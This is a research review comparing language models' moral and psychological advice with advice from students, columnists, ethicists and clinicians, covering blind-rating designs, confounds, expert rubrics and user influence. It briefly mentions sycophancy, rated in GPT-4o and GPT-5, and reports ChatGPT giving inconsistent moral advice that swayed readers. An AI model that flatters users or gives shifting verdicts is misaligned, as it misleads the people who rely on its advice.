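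For each dilemma, the researchers would list the reasons in the student's text and in the model's as bare statements. Writers would then turn each list into two texts of about the same length, one plainly worded and one polished. Checkers who did not know the study's purpose would write down the reasons they found in each text. If they found different reasons in the plain and polished versions, the writers would try again. Any phrase that could not be removed without losing a reason, such as "personal autonomy", would go on the list and appear in both versions. Each rater would then read one version for each dilemma, without knowing where it came from.

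These invented average ratings, on a seven-point scale, show three possible results.

| Possible result | Student's reasons, plain | Student's reasons, polished | Model's reasons, plain | Model's reasons, polished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly style | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Mostly reasons | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Both needed | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.0 |

A study that compared only the student's plain text with the model's polished text would find the model ahead by one point in all three rows. In the first row, polish adds 0.8 points whichever reasons the text contains, and the model's reasons add only 0.2, so good editing would almost close the gap for the student. In the second row, the model's reasons add 0.8 points, so the student would need better arguments to catch up.

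In the third row, polish adds 0.1 points to the student's reasons but 0.9 to the model's. Raters reward good reasons only when they are well written, so there is no single answer to how much of the lead comes from style. To detect this, researchers have to estimate how much the effect of polish differs between the two sets of reasons. That takes about four times as many ratings as estimating the average effect of polish with the same precision, and it also requires plenty of dilemmas.

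### Length

A longer text has room for more reasons and may look more thorough even when it only repeats itself. In Aharoni and colleagues' study, GPT-4's answers were about a dozen words longer than the students', enough for one more reason. The researchers asked the students for "a few sentences" but gave GPT-4 a character limit.

They left the difference in place to preserve GPT-4's natural manner. This makes sense for studying how people react to chatbots as they normally find them, but it is a drawback when the question is whether GPT-4's moral reasoning is better.

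The best evidence on length comes from Howe and colleagues' second survey, in which ChatGPT kept most of its lead over the columnists after the researchers cut its replies roughly in half. Garcia and colleagues also found no detectable link between a justification's length and agreement with it. Length therefore probably explains only a small part of the models' lead. It could matter more in very short texts, where one extra sentence adds proportionally more, but nobody has tested this with Aharoni and colleagues' scenarios.

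Researchers could adjust for length statistically by adding it to the equation that predicts the ratings, but this can also remove real differences in quality. If the longer answer is better because it mentions a child whom the shorter one omits, the adjustment attributes that advantage to length. It is fairer to give the human and the model the same low word limit, then repeat the comparison with a higher one. If the model's lead grows with the limit, researchers can check whether its longer answers include new considerations.

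### Warm and competent wording

Two studies from 2026 examine whether a chatbot's manner affects how moral people think it is. Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao with 447 people in China, mostly young, urban and well educated. Participants first chatted about stress for about six minutes with a chatbot that was either warm, with expressions of care and emojis, or formal, logical and efficient.

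The participants then read a moral dilemma that either did or did not put lives at risk. The chatbot gave a scripted recommendation, either to accept a smaller harm to prevent a larger one or to refuse to cause harm. Participants rated how capable it seemed of making deliberate moral choices, how much concern it seemed to feel for others, and how trustworthy it was.

The chatbot's tone by itself made little difference. Participants tended to trust the warm chatbot more when no lives were at risk. When lives were at risk, they thought the formal one was more capable of moral choice and moral feeling, particularly if it recommended the less harmful option. Zhang concluded that a chatbot's style has to fit the situation and that more empathy is not always better.

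Dolan reports the direction of these effects but not their size. The experiment had eight combinations of tone, stakes and recommendation, with about 56 participants in each if they were evenly spread. At that size, a difference between two groups has to reach about 0.37 standard deviations to be statistically significant. A result that depends on all three factors together should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

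These participants also knew that they were talking to a machine, so the experiment measured trust in a chatbot rather than blind ratings of advice. If the pattern holds for blind ratings, a warm model should do best with everyday letters and a formal one with dilemmas about killing. Earlier results fit this loosely, since ChatGPT beat columnists on empathy when it answered everyday letters, and the pedantic text-davinci-003 did best on personal dilemmas. But the columnists' jokes could also explain the first result, and the model's more popular verdicts could explain the second.

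Liew and colleagues surveyed 758 people in Malaysia, two-thirds of them aged 18 to 20. Participants read examples of dilemmas about matters such as relationships, religion and abortion, and imagined asking a chatbot like ChatGPT or Claude for advice. They then rated such chatbots on several qualities. Those who found chatbots more likeable or more intelligent also tended to rate them as more moral. With their other ratings held equal, participants who rated chatbots one standard deviation higher on likeability rated them 0.21 standard deviations higher on morality, and the figure for intelligence was 0.20.

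These links are weak. All the ratings together explained 30.6% of the variation in perceived morality, and leaving out either likeability or intelligence would lower that by only about 2.5 percentage points. Participants read no advice, so the survey cannot show that friendly wording makes a chatbot seem moral. People may instead like chatbots because they already think them moral. The researchers also dropped the item closest to style, that chatbots "communicate smoothly and elegantly", because it fitted poorly with related items.

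A blind experiment could test how tone affects ratings by giving raters warm and formal versions of the same recommendation and reasons, for both minor and serious dilemmas.

### The choice of human texts

A model's lead also depends on how hard the human writers tried and whom they were writing for. The students in Aharoni and colleagues' study were answering a questionnaire, and nobody asked them to be persuasive or thorough. Choosing the best of 68 answers helps, but even the best one was written quickly. Newspaper columnists put in more work, but they also write to entertain their other readers, as the reply to the marine biologist showed.

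Almost all the evidence on ethicists concerns one man, Appiah. More letters from his column would improve the estimate of how a model compares with him, but not of how it compares with ethicists in general. If ethicists' average ratings varied with a standard deviation of half a point on a seven-point scale, researchers could estimate the profession's average to within about 0.3 points using replies from ten ethicists, but only to within about a full point using replies from one. With one ethicist, they also could not check how much ethicists vary.

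*When AI Gives Advice* used stronger human texts than typical survey answers. For each of fifty Reddit posts seeking advice about well-being, the researchers compared replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 with the top comment and one at the 90th percentile. Expert raters made over 1,200 evaluations of these 200 replies and ranked both models clearly above both kinds of comment. This suggests that the models' lead does not depend on choosing poor human texts. However, a comment can do well on Reddit because it is funny or was posted early, and results from posts about well-being may not apply to moral dilemmas.

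Researchers could make a better comparison by recruiting several writers of each kind, such as students, columnists, clergy and ethicists. They would all answer the same letters, with the same time and pay, knowing that only the letter writer would read the reply. Researchers could then see how much the result depends on who the writers are and how much on their working conditions.

### Other weaknesses of the designs

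The main studies share several further limitations.

| Study | Models | Dilemmas | Human writers | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howe and colleagues | GPT-4 | 50 | Columnists from ten columns | Mechanical Turk workers |
| Terwiesch and Meincke | GPT-4 | 20 | Appiah | Prolific participants, MBA students and 17 experts |
| Aharoni and colleagues | GPT-4 | 10 | Philosophy students | Americans |
| Garcia and colleagues | Two GPT-3.5 models | 60 | 30 members of the public | 90% in Britain, 10% in the US |
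| Dillion and colleagues, second experiment | GPT-4o | 50 | Appiah | Americans |

Extra raters cannot make up for having only ten or twenty dilemmas, but dilemmas are easy to add if each rater sees only some of them, as in Garcia and colleagues' study.

Several of the studies also used a single reply from the model for each dilemma. Language models generate text partly at random, so a second reply might have been better or worse. If the average ratings of GPT-4's possible replies to a letter have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, using one reply per letter adds about 0.18 points of uncertainty either way to an average over twenty letters. GPT-4's estimated lead over Appiah in the Wharton pilot was only 0.11 points.

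Models' moral judgments also depend on how the question is worded. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found them highly sensitive to changes as trivial as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", and concluded that earlier claims about the models' moral judgments could not be upheld. The problem may be shrinking, though not in every model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested for several kinds of bias in models' answers to yes-or-no moral questions. It found clear biases in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 but little sign of them in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 when it reasoned before answering.

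Both papers concern verdicts rather than written advice, but an adviser whose verdict changes with the labels will also give different advice. Garcia and colleagues dealt with random variation by collecting thirty answers per question from each model. Aharoni and colleagues recommend that future studies also vary the wording of the prompt, use several models and repeat the test over time.

Ratings of different qualities overlap, as they did in Howe and colleagues' surveys. In Aharoni and colleagues' study, the answers to the ten questions had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.824, a measure of how closely answers to different questions rise and fall together. If every pair of questions has the same correlation *r*, then

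0.824 = 10*r* / (1 + 9*r*)

which gives an *r* of about 0.32. Averaging ten questions correlated at that level removes only as much noise as averaging two or three unrelated ones. To find out whether a model is fairer as well as more intelligent, researchers could put each question to a different group of raters. A rater's opinion of the writer's intelligence could then no longer spill over into the score for fairness, though a general liking for the text still could.

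Most of the raters were Americans or Britons who take online surveys, and they may share any Western leanings in the models' advice. Aharoni and colleagues' raters also had little experience of chatbots, averaging 2.12 on a 1-to-5 scale of how much they had talked to a language model in the past month. Among Liew and colleagues' young Malaysians, 76% used chatbots at least a few times a week, and 54% had used them for personal advice. People who know chatbots' style well may trust it more or may be tired of it, so the early ratings could be out of date even for the same models.

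Finally, the raters were reading about other people's problems. They could judge whether advice sounded sensible, but they didn't know, for example, whether a letter writer's sister would ever accept an apology, and they didn't have to act on the advice or live with the result. It is unclear whether real advice-seekers would rate the models higher or lower, since someone in distress might accept almost any clear answer or might notice at once that a reply has missed the point. Researchers could study this by recruiting people with a current moral problem, randomly giving them a reply from a model or from a person, and asking a month later what they did and whether they regret it.

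### Which models people have rated

These studies tested old models. Garcia and colleagues published their paper in August 2026 but collected their data in early 2024, from models older than GPT-4. They describe their results as a snapshot of one generation and say the size of the preference for machine answers needs retesting. The other studies in the table used early versions of GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Kilov and colleagues' experiments included the slightly newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025.

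No study appears to have asked readers to compare moral advice from a model released in 2026 with a person's without telling them which was which. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compares human answers with those of fairly recent models, but scores them on fourteen criteria, such as duty, long-term utility and practical wisdom, taken from three moral theories. The human answers averaged 74.5 out of 100, compared with 83.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 84.4 for Qwen 3.5 and 89.2 for GPT-5. The human answers did worst on practical wisdom, scoring 58.8 against GPT-5's 79.4. These results suggest that newer models still do well, but they measure how well answers meet the standards of moral theories, which may differ from what readers like.

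In *When AI Gives Advice*, the expert raters scored GPT-4o slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 on every quality except sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. They ranked the two models' replies about equally overall and GPT-4o's higher for long-term benefit, though by a margin that could be due to chance. The pattern was the same when three of the researchers rated replies to twenty posts from November 2025, which were too recent to be in GPT-4o's training data.

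## What expert judges and expert-written standards show, 2025 to 2026

Few of the raters in these comparisons had any training in ethics. A trained philosopher might notice that a warm, well-organised reply ignores the person with the most to lose, while a lay reader rates it highly. The Wharton panel of seventeen experts was too small to settle whether this happens. Some other researchers have asked philosophers to write answers for laypeople to judge, and others have asked them to write down what a good answer should contain.

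### Whether training steadies moral judgment

Experts are useful as judges only if training improves their judgment, and the evidence on that is mixed. When psychologists showed that irrelevant details sway people's moral verdicts, some philosophers replied that the participants were laypeople and that experts would do better. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, calls this reply the expertise defense. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) weakened it in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, which found that the order of cases shifts philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's.

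The follow-up *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) looked for conditions under which philosophers would do better. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields, who rated actions from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Flipping a switch to divert a runaway boxcar from five people towards one averaged 3.2 when participants read that case first, but 4.2 when they had just read a case in which someone pushes or drops a person into the boxcar's path. Philosophers' ratings shifted about as much as the other academics' did. Making participants wait fifteen seconds and telling them to consider other versions of the case did not reduce the shift, and it was no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these dilemmas.

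Wording also affected participants' choices. They chose between a programme certain to save some of the people at risk and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Among the philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, compared with 32% when they were described in terms of lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

These results concern verdicts on puzzle cases, which participants typically gave within a minute or two. Judging someone else's reasons is a different task. A philosopher may be unsure whether to flip the switch but still immediately see that an argument contradicts itself or leaves somebody out. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves cite a 1991 study by Kuhn that found philosophy graduate students substantially better than other groups, including schoolteachers, at evaluating arguments and evidence.

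But philosophers' verdicts can affect their reasons. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases also affected which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. Support for the doctrine that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect was 62% after one order and 46% after the other. The follow-up did not reproduce this (59% and 62%), although philosophers' support for a different principle, about harming people face to face, depended on which cases they had read. An expert's overall preference between two pieces of advice may therefore be no more stable than a layperson's. Training is more likely to help when the expert has to say what is missing from an answer.

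### Philosophers' answers before lay raters

Kilov and colleagues wanted to test moral competence, which requires recognising and weighing what matters as well as reaching an acceptable verdict. They set five tasks for each scenario: identifying the morally relevant features, dividing 100 points among them by importance, explaining why each one matters, reaching an overall judgment, and naming any further information that would help. Someone could do well on the first task and badly on the second, for instance by noticing that a child is involved but giving the child almost no weight.

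Six models from 2024 and early 2025 did these tasks: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's V3. In each experiment, 22 laypeople did them too. Kilov and colleagues concede in the version published in 2026 conference proceedings that outscoring laypeople is a fairly low bar. They therefore also recruited twelve professional moral philosophers for the second experiment.

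All the raters, however, were laypeople recruited through Prolific, 590 in the first experiment and 586 in the second. They compared pairs of answers on each of the five abilities. The study is therefore evidence about how the public judges philosophers' answers.

Kilov and colleagues argue that people who write ready-made vignettes, like the published ones in their first experiment, have already done much of the work of identifying what matters morally. They leave out irrelevant details, use words like "steal" and "lie", and end with an explicit dilemma. For example, a ready-made vignette might say that a carer steals from an old man. A rawer version might mention, among many irrelevant details, that she paid for her own shopping with his card. The new cases in their second experiment were more like the rawer version.

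The table lists the models that differed significantly from laypeople, with the estimated share of comparisons each would win against a lay answer.

| Ability | Ready-made vignettes | New cases with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying what matters morally | GPT-4o 58%, o1 56%, DeepSeek 54%, Claude 53% | DeepSeek 47%, Gemini 45%, Claude 41% |
| Weighing its importance | GPT-4o 57%, o1 56%, Claude 54% | Gemini 46%, Claude 42% |
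| Explaining why it matters | GPT-4o 54% | None |
| Reaching a clear conclusion | Llama 55% | None |
| Spotting missing information | DeepSeek 55%, Llama 55%, GPT-4o 54%, Gemini 54% | Gemini (above 50%) |

With the ready-made vignettes, no model did significantly worse than laypeople at anything. With the new cases, half the models did worse than laypeople at finding the relevant facts, though they still explained their reasons and drew conclusions about as well. This suggests that the models were weaker at noticing what matters than at discussing it. The letters in the advice-column studies probably fall between the two kinds of case, because the letter writers include irrelevant details but also know what is troubling them and usually ask about it.

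The smaller differences need caution. Each experiment involved at least thirty comparisons at the usual threshold for significance, so chance alone would produce one or two significant differences. Raters also saw only one answer from each model to each scenario. Even Claude's poor result therefore rests on twelve answers, although it is very unlikely to be due to chance variation among raters. GPT-4o had rewritten the cases for the second experiment, which may have made them easier for it, but o1 and Llama, which rewrote none, also matched laypeople.

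The philosophers did not significantly outscore laypeople on any of the five abilities. Their estimated score for reaching clear conclusions was the highest of any group, but it corresponded to winning only about 52% of comparisons with lay answers. Judging by which other differences reached significance, the true figure could plausibly be as high as 56%. Kilov and colleagues conclude that the laypeople reasoned about as well as the philosophers on these cases.

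That conclusion is too strong. The researchers showed raters only the best human answer to each scenario, and they had about five lay answers to choose from but only three from philosophers, so the lay answers were more heavily selected. Lay raters may also have missed what was better about a philosopher's answer, and only expert raters could have tested that. Still, the same raters marked Claude down for picking out the wrong features, so they weren't just rewarding fluent prose.

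The raters also did not agree very closely with one another. In the second experiment, on average, 73% of the raters who judged the same pair on the same question chose the most common answer. If eight people chose between two answers at random, an average of 64% would choose the most common one.

### A marking scheme written by philosophers

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had experts set out in advance what a good answer to each of 1,000 moral dilemmas would include, rather than asking them which answers they liked. The 53 experts specialized in moral philosophy, and about two-thirds had doctorates. For each dilemma, one expert wrote a rubric, or list of weighted criteria, and another reviewed it. Some dilemmas are everyday questions, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. In others, an AI system has to act by itself, for example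 by deciding whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

Each rubric has at least 20 criteria, and there are 23,018 in all. The experts weighted them from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). On the scale that Chiu and colleagues describe, an answer earns credit for including good points and for avoiding bad ones:

score = 100 × (weight of good points included + weight of bad points avoided) / total weight

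Suppose the rubric for the unappealing meal had only three criteria: recognising the friend's feelings (+3), suggesting an honest way to eat less (+2) and advising the guest to mock the food (−3). A reply that only recognised the friend's feelings would score 100 × (3 + 3) / 8 = 75. The real rubrics have few negative criteria, so an empty reply would score only about 10.

A language model, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Chiu and colleagues checked candidate judges against human experts on 7,176 decisions. They measured accuracy with F1, which penalises both missed points and wrongly credited ones, and reported each judge's score on the group of answers it handled worst. GPT-oss-120b scored 76 out of 100. GPT-5 scored 77 but cost about eighty times as much. GPT-oss-120b therefore makes a fair number of mistakes on single criteria, though some will cancel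 out over hundreds of cases.

The main results cover fourteen models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What the experts looked for | Average share satisfied | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant considerations | 52.7% | 32.1% to 69.1% |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% | 32.1% to 71.0% |
| Explaining how considerations bear on each other | 47.9% | 26.9% to 65.1% |
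| Helping the person decide | 50.1% | 27.0% to 71.1% |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1% | 72.0% to 85.5% |

(Chiu and colleagues give lower averages for some rows in their running text, but their figures for individual models support the ones above.)

The models did best at avoiding harm, which is also the easiest standard to meet because a vague answer is unlikely to recommend anything illegal. They did worst at explaining how considerations affect one another. In a case about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer left out the risk that students who rely on the tutor may stop thinking for themselves and then play worse in tournaments. Claude Opus 4.1 tended to introduce its answers as balanced analyses without proposing concrete steps, and it met only 32.3% of the helpfulness criteria. Lay raters might miss this flaw, because an answer that discusses every side can seem wise even if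 it doesn't help the reader choose.

However, these scores are for the models' thinking traces, the notes a model produces before its final answer, not for the advice itself. For some models, including OpenAI's, the available trace is usually a summary, so a low score may only mean that the summary left something out. Trace scores also predicted final-answer scores poorly. The correlation was 0.21, or 0.47 after adjusting for length, and neither was statistically significant.

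Length also affected the results, because longer notes have more chances to meet a criterion. Chiu and colleagues compared models of different sizes within five families, and the largest model did not score highest in any of them. After adjustment for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five.

MoReBench scores had almost no correlation with models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. This is weak evidence that users don't reward the reasoning that philosophers value, because users vote on final answers to all kinds of questions, not on notes about moral dilemmas. With only fourteen models, a correlation also has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so a moderate one could easily be missed.

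Chiu and colleagues tested whether expert-written rubrics reward agreement with the expert who wrote them. They asked eleven experts to write analyses of thirty cases, arguing for opposite conclusions. Good analyses scored 0.53 on one side and 0.55 on the other, so the rubrics did not noticeably favour either conclusion.

Models may still favour some ways of reasoning. In a separate set of 150 cases, experts wrote rubrics for reasoning within one named moral theory. Models averaged 65.9% for Kant's ethics and 64.8% for Bentham's, but 58.0% for Aristotle's, which centres on good character. Models might therefore satisfy an expert who reasons as Aristotle did less easily than one who judges actions by their consequences.

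### Whether the marking scheme is too strict

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that MoReBench makes models look worse than they are because the experts and the models did different tasks. The experts listed everything a good analysis should cover, whereas the models had to write an analysis, and nobody fits every relevant consideration into one answer. Lazar had earlier co-written the more pessimistic paper by Kilov and colleagues.

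Zhu and Lazar therefore also asked models to write rubrics. GPT-oss-120b then checked what share of the experts' rubrics, by weight, also appeared in the models' rubrics. These are the results for 100 cases.

| Model | Experts' points in the model's rubric | Score for the model's open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
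| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

The first three models can evidently list most of the considerations that philosophers list, but they leave many out of their answers. If so, a user might get better advice by first asking the model what a good answer should take into account.

But the small models' results make the rubric scores hard to interpret. Llama 3.2 3B is tiny by current standards, with about three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), yet it captured 81.2% of the experts' points. Llama 3.1 8B did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The strong models scored at least 9.8 points higher than the weak ones on the open answers, but their rubric scores hardly differed. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have enough moral knowledge. Alternatively, a long list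 of standard items, such as the interests of everyone affected and the importance of honesty, may match most of what any philosopher writes about any dilemma.

The judge may also have been lenient. It checked whether each open answer fulfilled the expert's criterion, but for the rubrics it checked only whether the criterion's underlying moral point appeared somewhere in the list, which is an easier standard. This difference could explain part of the gap between the two columns. A useful control would be to score each model's rubric against the experts' criteria for an unrelated dilemma. If the rubric still captured 60% of them, a score of 81% would be much less impressive.

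Someone deciding whether to report a friend for abusing her nannies needs to know which considerations matter most and what to do, so even a perfect list of considerations would not be advice. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations and organising them into a sound answer are different abilities.

Across 100 cases and eleven models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in an expert's, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. They had picked cases in which the experts seemed to have the most points of their own, so the ratio might be higher elsewhere. However, 2,559 of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. As Zhu and Lazar partly concede, many of these are more like instructions for writing a good essay than moral considerations. Excluding that category from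 both sides lowers the ratio to about 1.6 to 1. The experts more often added consequences specific to the case, such as damage to someone's career or to an institution.

Zhu and Lazar also object to the wording of the experts' criteria. They collected 5,181 pairs of criteria in which an expert and a model had made the same or a closely related point, and checked the same answers against both versions. The answers met the model's version 89.4% of the time and the expert's 81.4%. The experts had often combined two demands in one criterion, for example that a solution be both suitable and humane, although their instructions were to cover one thing per criterion. This is good evidence that wording lowered the scores somewhat. Some of the eight-point gap could still arise because the judge was a model and matched other models' phrasing more easily.

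Rewriting the criteria had a larger effect on scores. MoReBench's instructions required each criterion to describe something that most good answers would include, whatever their line of argument. Zhu and Lazar judged that 44% of 11,450 criteria broke this rule. After they had models rewrite those criteria, the average score of thirteen models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Making criteria more general will usually raise scores, whether or not the originals were unfair. The experts' instructions also contained conflicting aims, because each criterion had to be specific to the dilemma but general enough for most good answers. In the chess case, an expert might require an answer to explain that students who rely on the tutor could play worse in tournaments. A more general version might only require it to consider the tutor's effects on students. More answers would meet the general version, but noticing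 the specific effect may be what distinguishes a thoughtful analysis from a routine one. After the rewriting, Google's small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the test barely distinguished between them.

The 44% figure also depends on a model's classifications. GPT-5.4 classified criteria as breaking the rule and proposed new wording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed its proposals. Both were among the thirteen models whose scores rose. Zhu and Lazar chose GPT-5.4 because it was the strictest of three models they tried, so a different judge would probably have flagged fewer criteria. Moral philosophers could check a sample of the old and new versions without knowing which was which. If they preferred the new versions, the case against the original scores would be much stronger.

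Zhu and Lazar write that without human analyses for comparison, nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is above or below human level. The experts' analyses of thirty cases partly provide that comparison. On the scale that Chiu and colleagues describe, the experts' results correspond to 53 and 55 out of 100, well below the scores for the models' open answers in 2026. But the experts wrote only about 500 words per case, and longer answers tend to score higher. The scale is also uncertain, because the published formula, taken literally, runs from −1 to 1. In that case the experts' results would correspond to about 77 out of 100, slightly ahead of the models. Even then, an expert's careful analysis would have missed nearly a quarter of what another expert considered important.

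### Clinicians and young people rating psychological advice

Experts and laypeople did not judge the same answers in any of this work. Some researchers have had both groups judge the same psychological advice, which is a useful comparison from outside ethics. Psychologists train to treat anxiety and grief, not to settle moral questions, but people write to them about many of the same quarrels and relationships that they take to advice columnists.

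Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, asked 43 licensed clinicians in Sweden, nearly all of them psychologists, to rate replies to letters in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*. Psychologists, psychotherapists or psychiatrists had written one reply to each letter, and GPT-4, given twenty earlier columns to draw on, had written the other. Like the laypeople in Howe and colleagues' surveys, the clinicians found the model's advice more empathetic, giving it 3.45 for emotional empathy on a five-point scale and the experts' advice 3.05. They also gave GPT-4 a higher score for scientific quality, 3.46 against 3.21, but the difference was not statistically significant.

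It also did not help them recognise the model. They identified the author correctly 45% of the time, no better than chance. But their guesses were closely linked to their ratings. Replies they attributed to an expert averaged 4.12 for emotional empathy, against 2.42 for those they attributed to AI. That gap was about four times as large as the one between replies actually written by experts and by AI. When they believed an expert had written a reply, they preferred it 94% of the time.

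Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this as a bias in favour of human experts. As in Garcia and colleagues' study, however, the ratings could have influenced the guesses instead. The study was also small. The researchers had planned for 64 clinicians but ran short of money and time. They used only six letters, and one columnist wrote about two-thirds of the human replies.

Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg (2026), in *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, took 36 questions from ung.no, a Norwegian government website where professionals answer young people's questions. In 2023, 123 people aged 16 to 20 and 31 of the site's professionals rated the site's answers and GPT-4's without knowing which was which. The young people found GPT-4's answers significantly more relevant and useful, while the professionals rated the two sources about equally.

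| Recommended | Young people | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answers | 52% | 42% |
| The professionals' answers | 19% | 35% |
| No overall preference | 29% | 23% |

The professionals seem to have given less favorable judgments, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.13), as with the Wharton panel.

Their comments differed more. Of the professionals, 84% mentioned a problem with at least one answer, compared with 49% of the young people. More professionals than young people found GPT-4's answers too factual (23% versus 9%) or objected to its mentions of medical diagnoses (13% versus 2%). One professional complained that manuals of psychiatric diagnosis were irrelevant to a young person. This is the best evidence here that experts notice flaws that laypeople overlook.

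However, more of the experts called the human answers too detailed or hard to follow (21%) than said so of GPT-4's (16%). The experts were not neutral, because they worked for the website that had supplied the human answers, and some may have been judging their colleagues' work or even their own. Skjuve and colleagues suggest that the experts' criticisms reflect the site's guidelines, which GPT-4 had not received.

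In other research that Skjuve and colleagues review, experts and laypeople disagreed more clearly when the questions were factual. In a study by Kim and colleagues, laypeople found ChatGPT's answers to questions about sleep more helpful than those of sleep specialists, while professionals found the specialists' answers more helpful. Both groups thought ChatGPT more empathetic. On relationship problems, Vowels found that participants rated ChatGPT above relationship experts and that therapists also judged its answers helpful and empathetic. A sleep specialist can catch errors that a layperson cannot recognise. Advice about a troubled marriage, like much moral advice, contains fewer facts that only a specialist could check.

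Researchers could test moral advice more directly by having ethicists and laypeople read the same replies, choose between them and list each reply's faults. The laypeople could then read the ethicists' lists and choose again. If many changed their minds, they had probably missed faults they cared about. If they kept their original choices, the two groups would seem to want different things from advice.

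## Whether people prefer the advice that is correct

To find out whether people prefer correct advice, researchers need a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on how much anyone likes the reply. Without one, when an ethicist and a layperson disagree about which of two replies is better, asking a third person only adds another opinion. Several such standards exist, but each covers only part of what makes advice good.

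### What could count as correct

If a man asked whether he could stop repaying a loan from his sister, who earns more than he does, almost everyone would reject advice to forge a receipt. Clear cases like this can help identify a dangerous adviser, but they don't show which of two sensible advisers is better, and people seldom need advice about them. Widespread agreement can also be wrong, as it was in the many societies that accepted slavery.

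Factual premises are easier to check. For example, a lawyer can point out that it is false to claim a loan is never legally binding without a written contract. But a reply can be factually correct and still be poor advice, because the man is mainly asking what he owes his sister rather than what the law requires.

An adviser should also treat equivalent cases alike. If it tells the man that he may stop paying and tells his sister that he may not, we can tell that one of the answers is wrong without knowing which. However, an adviser that always sided with borrowers would pass this test, so consistency can't show that an answer is right. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that superficial edits to everyday dilemmas had little effect on models' verdicts. Telling the story from another point of view, or asking for the explanation before the verdict, had a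 larger effect. The changes were concentrated in cases that were already borderline.

The opposite failure is to treat cases alike when they differ in a way that matters. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reworded short scenarios to change their moral meaning. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones. Older models such as GPT-3.5-turbo largely rated the two campaigns as equally moral, apparently failing to account for whether the convictions were rightful. In another pair of scenarios, people approved of setting traps for rats but not for stray cats, while the models rated both as wrong. This is less clearly a mistake, since someone who cares about animals might also disapprove of both. Deciding which facts an adviser should notice therefore takes some moral judgment, as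 it did for the philosophers who wrote MoReBench's rubrics.

Finally, researchers can look at what happens to people who follow the advice. If the man keeps the money and his sister never speaks to him again, the advice was probably bad for him. But results depend partly on luck, and the advice may harm his sister even if it works out well for him.

### Opposite advice on the same dilemma

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested how readers respond to advice that must sometimes be wrong because it is inconsistent. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they repeatedly asked it whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time and changing only the wording of the question. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and the researchers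 kept three answers of each kind.

They then gave each American participant a runaway-trolley dilemma like those Garcia and colleagues used, about either flipping a switch to divert the trolley or pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop it. Before judging whether the sacrifice was right, each participant read one of the six answers, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". The sacrifice might be right in the switch dilemma and wrong in the bridge dilemma, but within each dilemma, the arguments for and against it can't both have the right conclusion.

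The researchers recruited 1,851 people, but only 767 (41%) could say afterwards both who had advised them and what the advice was. As planned, the analysis covers only these people. In both dilemmas, those who had read an argument for the sacrifice approved of it more often than those who had read an argument against it. The table gives each comparison's z statistic, the effect divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

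| Dilemma | Advice attributed to a "moral advisor" | Advice attributed to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 9.94 | 5.37 |
| Switch | 3.74 | 3.76 |

Krügel and colleagues show the percentages only in a chart. If the 767 people were divided equally among the eight combinations of dilemma, advice and attribution, and opinion was split roughly in half, the ChatGPT results would correspond to gaps of about 40 percentage points for the bridge and 27 for the switch. These figures are rough because the groups may have been unequal, but the effects are still large for a single short text. Whichever conclusion is right, people were more likely to reach the wrong one if they had read advice supporting it.

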